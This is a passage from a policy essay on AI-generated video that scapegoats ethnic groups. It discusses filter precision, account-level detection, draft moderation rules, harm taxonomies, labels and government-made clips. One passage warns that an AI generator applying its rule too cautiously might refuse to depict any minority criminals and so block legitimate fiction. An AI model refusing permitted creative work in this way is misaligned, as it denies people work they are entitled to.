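Human review makes the filter more useful. At one minute each, the 10,790 flagged requests would take about 180 hours to review, which is a lot but far less than checking all million requests. Reviewers also have an easier task than the filter, because about one in 13 flagged requests is for scapegoating media, compared with one in 1,000 of all requests. Suppose reviewers confirm 90% of the correct flags and mistakenly confirm 5% of the wrong ones. The confirmed flags would then include 720 correct ones and about 500 wrong ones, a precision of 59%.

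*Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024) proposes a similar arrangement, in which a language model removes harmless items from the queue before people review it. But review works well only if reviewers can recognise a violation. Many reviewers would disagree about what "we" means in clip A, and more review time wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

### Eight clips out of ten

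A reviewer usually can't tell from one clip of a minority criminal whether its maker is scapegoating anyone. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (Rauh, Mellor and colleagues, 2022) calls this a distributional harm, meaning one that appears only in the aggregate. Its example is a language model that writes "he was a doctor". One such sentence is harmless, but the model does harm if it nearly always makes doctors male. The same reasoning applies to an account whose clips nearly always show criminals as Somali.

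Suppose an account has posted ten clips about crime, and eight show the same minority. If that group normally appears in 20% of such clips, and the clips are independent, the chance of eight or more is about one in 13,000. A platform that checked a million innocent accounts with ten crime clips each would still get about 78 false alarms, even though the same result seems conclusive for an account somebody already suspected.

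Even so, this is much better than the filter's result for single requests. Suppose that 1,000 of the million accounts single out the group and show it in 80% of their crime clips. About 680 of them would reach eight out of ten. With the 78 false alarms, precision would be about 90%.

However, this method only works when an account has posted enough clips. If the platform flagged accounts after three flagged clips out of three, an innocent account would have a 0.8% chance of being flagged, or 8,000 false alarms per million innocent accounts. The platform would have to wait for more clips to avoid this, so it would miss new accounts and anyone who opened a new one every week.

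### Choosing the baseline

The answer depends heavily on the 20%, which is only an assumption.

| Assumed baseline | False alarms per million accounts |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 |
| 20% | 78 |
| 30% | About 1,600 |
| 40% | About 12,300 |

The right baseline can be very different for an account with a narrow subject. In the Minnesota fraud cases, 87% of the people charged were of Somali descent. An honest account that reconstructed ten of those cases, chosen at random, would show eight or more Somali defendants about 87% of the time. A platform that used Somalis' share of the state's population as its baseline would flag that account almost automatically.

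Crime statistics are an obvious alternative, but they are hard to use, as a long argument about German news coverage shows. Logan's *German media disproportionately cover crimes where suspect is “foreign”* reports that a quarter of German TV crime reports in 2024 mentioned the suspect's origin, and that 94.6% of those concerned somebody who was non-German or had a migration background. *When “Overrepresentation” Is a Statistical Illusion* criticises comparing that figure with the non-German share of suspects in violent crimes, which is about 34%. Only about 24% of all the crime reports identified such suspects. The remaining reports must include some too, so the true share is higher, but these figures can't show whether it exceeds 34%. They do show that reporters mention origin mostly when it is foreign. *The criminal is always the foreigner?!*, which used a partly automated analysis of coverage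 from 2014 to 2019, found that culturally distant nationalities were only slightly overrepresented.

Police statistics aren't neutral either. In DW's *German crime figures* (2026), the criminologist Susann Prätor points out that non-Germans are younger on average, and that young men commit more crime everywhere. She also says that people are more likely to report somebody they perceive as foreign. A baseline taken from these statistics would build that bias into the test.

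Research on police stops offers a better method. *Doubly Robust Internal Benchmarking and False Discovery Rates for Detecting Racial Bias* (Ridgeway and MacDonald, 2009) describes a way to flag individual officers who might be biased. It uses an internal benchmark, which compares each officer's stops with those of other officers working in similar circumstances rather than with the city's population. The method also controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged officers who did nothing unusual. A platform could likewise compare an account with others that post AI-generated crime clips about the same region in the same month.

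An internal benchmark fails if the comparison accounts are scapegoating too. After Shirley's daycare video, an account that made eight fake Somali fraudsters in ten clips might have looked normal among accounts covering Minnesota fraud. The platform should therefore also use a baseline from before the news broke. It should also check whether the clips depict real cases, because creators can choose the defendants' ethnicity only if they invent the cases.

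### Acting on a pattern

Platforms already punish accounts for patterns of posts, but mostly when each post breaks a rule. In the Oversight Board's first case about a whole account, Meta had permanently disabled the account before it had enough strikes for automatic action. According to DRF (2026), a digital rights group, Meta's specialists had found a year of repeated violations, including incitement to violence. The Board upheld the ban but raised concerns about due process (Oversight Board, *Board Upholds Ban in First Accounts Case*). A strike system wouldn't work against an account that posts forty versions of clip A if no single version breaks a rule, because the account would have no strikes.

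AI companies could look for patterns even earlier. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, lists a user's past interactions among the evidence that can help detect misuse, but notes that some kinds of evidence raise privacy concerns. To find these patterns, a company would have to store its customers' requests and record the apparent ethnicity of the people in their videos, and many customers would reasonably object.

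People also disagree about whether a pattern can justify removing a post that would be acceptable alone. In the German "gang rape specialists" case, the Oversight Board's majority thought labels and reduced distribution wouldn't protect people from the cumulative effect of such posts. The minority called cumulative harm "so elastic as to depart from requirements of basic causation". That objection is stronger when the posts come from thousands of unconnected people, none of whom controls the total, than when the owner of a single account chose all ten clips.

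A platform can also act on a pattern without removing anything. *Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention* (2024) argues that platforms should use filtering to limit the serious harm that individually minor posts can add up to. In *Addressing Cumulative Online Harms Through Human Rights Law*, Baghdasaryan (2025) reports that TikTok began testing ways in 2021 to avoid recommending clusters of similar videos about subjects such as extreme dieting. TikTok could do the same with clips that show one ethnic group committing crimes. The 78 innocent accounts would then lose some of their audience, which is unfair but much easier to reverse than a ban.

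## Should it be a category of its own?

If a platform limits an account because eight out of ten of its crime clips show the same minority, it has to tell the owner which rule the account broke. Many companies would find it hard to name one. A company that wants a clearer rule could create a separate category for scapegoating media, list it as a subtype of hate speech, or write a clause on deception that explicitly covers groups.

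### Three sample rules

A separate category might read like this:

> We prohibit making or sharing realistic media that shows an invented event and presents fraud, crime or other wrongdoing as typical of an ethnic or religious group. If the meaning is unclear, we go by what ordinary viewers would conclude. The rule applies even if the media is labeled or the motive is harmless. You may reconstruct documented events, and you may make fiction, satire and criticism that don't present wrongdoing as typical of such a group.

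A company that would rather keep the matter under hate speech could add:

> Hate speech includes presenting crime or dishonesty as typical of a protected group, in words or pictures. This applies whether the claim is about what members are or what they do, and even if a fictional member of the group makes it.

A clause on deception could say:

> Don't make or share realistic media that misleads people about a person, organisation or group, including an ethnic or religious group. Media with a clear and lasting label saying the events are invented doesn't break this rule.

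The table shows whether each clip breaks each rule, and includes two extra versions for which the drafts give different results. The right answers are based on the assumptions that the aim is to stop false accusations against groups and that ordinary viewers take the "we" in clip A to mean the woman's ethnic group.

| Clip | Right answer | Separate category | Hate-speech subtype | Deception clause |
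|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: invented minority woman confesses | Yes | Probably | Probably not (wrong) | Yes |
| B: A with "they all do it" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B with an AI label | Yes | Yes | Yes | No (wrong) |
| C: A with a majority speaker | No | No | No | Yes (wrong) |
| D: labelled, accurate reconstruction | No | No | No | No |
| D with "they all do it" | Yes | No (wrong) | Yes | No (wrong) |
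| E: A with a slur and a dehumanising comparison | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The hate-speech draft probably misses A because reviewers are reluctant to call something hateful when they can read it innocently. The deception clause treats A and C as the same offence. That isn't unreasonable, since both are unlabelled fake interviews, but C doesn't scapegoat anybody. The separate category misses B's caption when somebody puts it under D, because the event in D really happened. Some people would say that the caption is then an opinion about a true story and should stay up. If they are right, the hate-speech draft is wrong to prohibit it.

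A company could also adopt both the hate-speech and deception drafts. Together they catch every clip in the table that should be caught, and their only mistake is requiring a label on C. The separate category would add coverage only for a labelled version of A, which the deception clause allows and the hate-speech draft probably misses. The original Atlanta video was such a clip. The case for a separate rule therefore depends heavily on whether a labelled confession with an ambiguous "we" should break any rule, and people are likely to disagree about that clip most.

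### Where existing taxonomies would put clip A

Standards bodies and researchers have already categorized the harms AI can cause. The generative AI profile in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a voluntary guide from the US standards agency, lists 12 risks, and clip A fits three of them: hateful content, which includes "denigrating or stereotypical content"; harmful bias; and information integrity, which covers disinformation.

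In a footnote, NIST suggests grouping the risks by cause, with harmful bias as a fault in the model and information integrity as misuse by people. Clip A would then count as misuse if the user asked for a minority woman, but as a model fault if the user asked for "a person who sells food stamps" and the generator made her a minority woman, even though viewers see the same video. NIST acknowledges that some risks overlap. If a company has a different team for each risk, each team could assume that another was handling clip A.

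The academic category of "representational harm" fits better. It means portraying some social groups less favourably than others, demeaning them or ignoring that they exist. *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (2022) distinguishes stereotyping, which relies on oversimplified beliefs about a group, from demeaning, which casts a group as lower in status and less deserving of respect. Clip A arguably does both. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) gives an example of demeaning that is even closer to scapegoating. Searches for first names common among Black people brought up a greater share of adverts containing the word "arrest" than searches for names common among white people. The harm came from the pattern across the adverts, as it does in a feed full of fake fraudsters.

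*The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) classifies hate speech under demeaning social groups, which makes it one of several kinds of representational harm. The hate-speech draft above instead classifies a representational harm under hate. This partly explains why it handles A badly, since a clip can demean a group without expressing hatred.

*Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed scheme. Under demeaning, it lists stigmatising a group "on basis of immorality, danger, or deviance", which describes an accusation of fraud well. But the researchers also discuss whether a negative statement about one person harms that person's group, and their answer would exclude some scapegoating clips.

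Corvi and colleagues use the example "Sally is terrible at math." FairPrism, a dataset of 5,000 prompts and AI-generated replies, treats this sentence as somewhat stereotyping of women, and "Women are terrible at math" as very stereotyping. Corvi and colleagues disagree about the first sentence because it doesn't connect Sally's maths to her being a woman and may only report how she did. Sally could also be a fictional character, and readers would need more of the story to know whether she is a caricature. On this view, the "we" in clip A is essential, because a woman who said "I sell mine" would be speaking only for herself. FairPrism's approach would count both versions, but it would also count many ordinary stories about individuals.

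Corvi and colleagues cover only text. Some of their doubts about Sally matter less for video, where viewers can see that the speaker is a woman and usually form an impression of her ethnicity. They also argue that people can sometimes use a slur about their own group affectionately, but a language model has no group, so its output can't be an insider's joke. The same reasoning applies to confessions, since nobody in clip A is really speaking about her own community. A rule that exempts people who talk about their own group shouldn't exempt an invented speaker, although the person who wrote the prompt might be a real member of the group making fun of it.

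### What a separate category would add

A company can't easily count these clips unless they have a category of their own. With one, it could report how many clips it blocked last quarter, how many users appealed, and which groups the clips accused. Corvi and colleagues distinguish what a system's output does, such as stigmatising a group, from its effects in the world, and reviewers can count clips that stigmatise a group without first proving that the clips changed anyone's opinion.

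A category also usually has an owner, who has to write the examples, train the reviewers and explain any sudden rise in the numbers. Having an owner is useful for a clip that fits three of NIST's risks.

With a separate category, reviewers also don't have to decide whether hatred is involved, which they often can't tell from the video. It would be easier to tell a comedian that a sketch presents fraud as typical of an ethnic group than that it is hate speech, and the comedian would have something specific to dispute in an appeal.

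NIST has set a precedent for naming a harm that older rules partly cover. It lists non-consensual intimate images by name, although rules on privacy and harassment would cover many of them. But clip A lacks two things those images have, an identifiable victim who can complain and general agreement on what counts.

Free-speech advocates have given companies another reason to write specific rules. Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025), of the think tank The Future of Free Speech, examined the rules of eight AI companies using four questions that a United Nations expert had proposed for internet companies: whom a hate-speech rule protects, why the company restricts the speech, what kinds of content the rule bans, and which users are exempt. Seven of the companies had hate-speech rules. Only Mistral AI listed the protected groups precisely enough, none gave a clear reason for the restriction,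 and none had an adequate exemption for users such as journalists.

If a company stretches a vague rule to cover clip A, these problems get worse, because users are even less able to predict what the company will ban. The draft for a separate category does better on the kind of content and on exemptions, though it would still need a stated reason and a definition of the groups. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues might still not support it, because they also want companies to show that they have looked for the tool that interferes least with speech, and a label interferes less than a ban.

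### Why a company might leave its list alone

Every new category makes it easier to argue for the next one. *AI-Generated Antisemitism*, by CyberWell, a group that monitors antisemitism online, treats such content as an emerging harm and evaluates how major platforms' policies address it. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate did similar work on AI images of Muslims in India. Research on one group makes sense, but a policy with an entry for each group would be unmanageable, and it would leave out groups that nobody was studying. A category based on the accusation rather than the group avoids this, but it adds another boundary to argue about. Clip E, for example, would belong to two categories, and a company that counted it in both would inflate its totals.

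Existing rules may also be enough. Anthropic's policy covers clip A mainly because its ban on misleading information mentions "a group", so another company could get most of the benefit by adding a few words. The free-speech organisation FIRE similarly argues that lawmakers should remember the law already protects people against defamation and fraud. Defamation law does little about clip A, so the argument works better for company policies, which can already use words such as "defamation" and "deceive" more broadly than a court would.

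The most serious objection is that companies don't enforce the rules they already have, and a new category makes no difference to a clip that nobody reviews. *Is It Real?* (2026), from URL Media, a network of news outlets that serve communities of colour, reports that fake encounters between Latinos and immigration agents go viral every day "without any warning or moderation from the platforms". Hedra's video generator accepted nearly all of ADL's prompts, even though the company has a fairly strong policy.

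A new rule could help in other cases, however. Meta's specialists reviewed the AI image of four men chasing a toddler and, in the Oversight Board's view, misjudged it. The Board asked for criteria for visual accusations, which amount to a hate-speech subtype. Before rewriting its rules, a company should find out whether its reviewers are seeing the clips. It needs better detection if they aren't, and a better rule if they see the clips but disagree.

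A company could also create a category for counting these clips without separately prohibiting them. Reviewers could tag every clip that accuses a group, whether they leave it up or remove it, and whichever rule they use to remove it. The company would get its numbers and could make one person responsible for them. This seems the best first step for a company that doesn't know how many of these clips it has, because a tag that turns out to be useless is much easier to drop than a published rule.

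### When some members of the group did it

Any of the three rules will run into cases like Minnesota, where much of the fraud was real. A defender of Judged4life's courtroom video could say it only dramatises what everybody knows is true.

Under a separate category, a reviewer would decide whether the event happened and whether the clip presents the wrongdoing as typical of the group, not whether any Somali person has ever committed fraud. Judged4life invented the defendant, and fraud isn't typical of local Somalis, very few of whom face charges. The rule would still let people say that most of the real defendants are of Somali descent, since that is a fact about the defendants.

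Docudrama is a harder case because a film-maker might combine three real offenders into one character and change the names, so that no scene happened exactly as shown. The exemption for documented events could cover this if the film-maker can name the cases. An AI company can't check court records for every request, but it can let users supply them when they appeal. This is easy for someone adapting a court transcript but much harder for a journalist who wants to re-enact an allegation that hasn't reached court. A company that insists on a conviction would make reporting on fraud harder just when it is most valuable.

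### Villains and jokes

Fiction needs criminals of every background, and NIST notes that invented content can be what the user wants in images and video. A company that applies its rule too cautiously might refuse to generate any minority criminals. That would stop a director from adapting a novel about a Somali gang with its tool, and could also block a film about police wrongly accusing a Somali man.

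A reasonable test is whether the story works for a viewer who thinks the group is no more criminal than any other. Most crime dramas pass this test, but the London clip about the American couple doesn't. A filter may see only 15 seconds of a two-hour script, though, which is the same problem Corvi and colleagues have with Sally. A company should probably lean towards allowing a single clip with a plausible story around it, and accept that some people will call their propaganda fiction.

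A California law, A.B. 2839, shows how a rule on deception can go wrong. It banned people from sharing "deceptive" digitally altered media about election candidates. FIRE objected that somebody who shared a fake to expose it could break the law, and that comedians would have to label their jokes. A court ruled against the law, calling it a "blunt tool that hinders humorous expression", according to *California's War on Satire and a Victory for the First Amendment*, a blog post from the Federalist Society, a conservative legal group. The post argues that the best answer to satire is more speech.

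A company can avoid the first problem by exempting criticism, as the draft for a separate category does. The objection about jokes still applies to the deception clause, which allows an unlabelled parody only if reviewers agree that it wouldn't mislead anyone.

FIRE also criticises state bills that define deepfakes so broadly that they include content that "doesn't depict an identifiable person". Any rule that covers clip A has to include such content, so it conflicts directly with FIRE's position. But FIRE is writing about laws, and losing an account is much less serious than a lawsuit or a fine. The difference shrinks if a few companies make nearly all the good video generators and all adopt the same rule.

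### Immigration, welfare and the party in power

People need to be able to argue that immigration is too high or that welfare fraud is common, even if they get their facts wrong. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues point out that international human rights law protects disinformation in principle and doesn't allow a general ban on mistaken opinions. They also found that most AI models were more likely to write abstract arguments on controversial subjects than social media posts. A company that adds another rule about groups could easily make its models even less likely to write about such subjects.

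The best reply, already made to Dworkin's argument, is that people can give their opinion without faking evidence for it. That reply works for the separate category and the deception clause, which cover only realistic media, but not for the hate-speech draft, which also covers written opinions and would need a much more careful exemption for political argument.

Unequal enforcement is a bigger risk. In an article about government pressure on AI companies, FIRE says free expression "shouldn't rise and fall with the party in power". A company that wants to please one government could remove clips that accuse Somalis and ignore those that accuse white Christians, then do the opposite after an election. A neutrally worded rule wouldn't prevent this, because the bias would be in which clips reviewers noticed.

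One argument for a separate category is that a company could publish numbers for it, which would make such bias easier to see. If the company reported how many clips it removed for each accused group, along with results from matched pairs, outsiders could at least ask why the numbers changed in January. A vague rule against "deceit" leaves no such record. People would still argue about the numbers, since one group may face more fakes than another.

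### What the AI company can't see

Users can add a caption after they download a video, so an AI company can't reliably block clip B under any rule. It would be unfair to judge its filters as though it could.

An AI company's usage policy can cover more than its filters do. Anthropic's ban on misleading information covers people who "create or disseminate" it, so a customer who makes an innocent-looking clip and posts it with a false caption still breaks the rule. The company can act if somebody reports the post and it can trace the file to an account. Platforms have to deal with anyone else who adds a false caption to the clip. The two kinds of company could share a definition, but the generator should apply it to the request and the video, and the platform should apply it to the video and its caption.

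### Options short of refusal

A company that isn't sure whether clip A breaks its rules can make it with a visible label instead of refusing, though the experiments on deepfakes suggest that many labels will be too weak. In one experiment, Clark and Lewandowsky asked people how they knew that a confession was fake. Of the 52 who realised it was, 22 mentioned the warning and 32 mentioned something about the video itself, such as a visual flaw. As generators improve, there will be fewer flaws to notice, and viewers will have to rely more on the label.

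Spearing and colleagues showed their warning by itself for at least five seconds before the video, and they note that real labels are often subtle and easy to miss. A full-screen notice at the start would be closer to what they tested than a small "AI" tag in the corner. They also suggest that people keep relying on a fake accusation because they have no other explanation of what happened. If so, a label that also gave the real rate of food-stamp fraud might work better than one that only called the clip fake, but nobody seems to have tested this on accusations against a group.

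Labeling real media as fake also does damage. When Clark and Lewandowsky told people that a genuine recording of an actor confessing was a deepfake, the average guilt rating was 1.29, compared with 2.18 without the warning. An AI company can confidently label its own output, but a platform that guesses whether media is AI-generated could discredit real evidence.

If someone requests clip A, the company could also ask whether the interview depicts a real case, or offer to make the clip with "dramatisation" on the screen throughout. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues praise companies for moving in this direction, including OpenAI, which has tried to replace some outright refusals with safer answers. Users can lie about their purpose, but if a user promises to keep the notice and then crops it out, the company has a clear reason to act and doesn't need to argue about what "we" means.

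Some users could get permission in advance. Anthropic runs programmes that let people in cybersecurity or the life sciences apply for adjusted safeguards. A similar programme might suit a documentary studio or a team building the kind of test set described earlier, but it would make no sense for somebody who wants to make one sketch.

Limits on repeated production are probably the best match for a harm that builds up over many clips. Anthropic's policy already allows it to "throttle", or slow down, service for customers it suspects of violations. But to count how often an account shows one ethnicity committing crimes, a company would have to classify faces by race. Anthropic forbids its customers to use Claude to infer people's race from biometric data, except for content moderation. That exception would permit such counting, but the need for it shows how sensitive the practice is.

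A less intrusive approach might be for a company to limit near-identical scripts, such as forty versions of a street confession about benefits, without recording who appears in them. This would slow down a content farm and barely affect someone making a film. Researchers who needed many versions of the same clip would have to ask for an exemption, and anyone who used a different story each time would get around the limit.

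Platforms have their own milder options. During the British riots of 2024, Meta left up several posts that gave a false name for the Southport attacker, but labelled them as false, stopped recommending them and showed them lower in followers' feeds. According to the Oversight Board, Meta says this reduced their visibility within hours. Fact-checkers can easily check a false name, but they might need days to check a fake confession by an unnamed woman.

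### When a government makes the clip

Only the hate-speech draft covers the White House's animated trailer about Somali immigrants. The separate category and the deception clause don't apply because the trailer isn't realistic. A company could close this gap in the separate category by deleting "realistic", but then the rule would cover every political cartoon about immigration.

Governments also have more power than other makers to act on the belief that a group is guilty. The Independent reports that around the time of the trailer, the Small Business Administration, a federal agency that supports small firms, suspended nearly 7,000 borrowers in Minnesota over pandemic programmes. The trailer didn't cause those suspensions, but both came from the same presidential administration. The Rabat Plan of Action, United Nations guidance on when hate speech should be a crime, treats the speaker's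 status as one of six factors, along with context, intent, content, reach and the likelihood of harm. By that standard, a government deserves more scrutiny than an anonymous TikTok account.

Platforms often have a good reason to leave up a government's clip, because citizens need to know what their government says about them. Platforms can still label the clip and stop recommending it. That reason doesn't apply to the company whose model would make the clip. Refusing to make it removes nothing from the public record, and officials can still make the same accusation in a speech.

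Refusing a government may be expensive, especially for a company that sells to it. A company that tailors its restrictions for government customers, as Anthropic can, could say publicly whether those customers must still follow its rule on accusing ethnic and religious groups.
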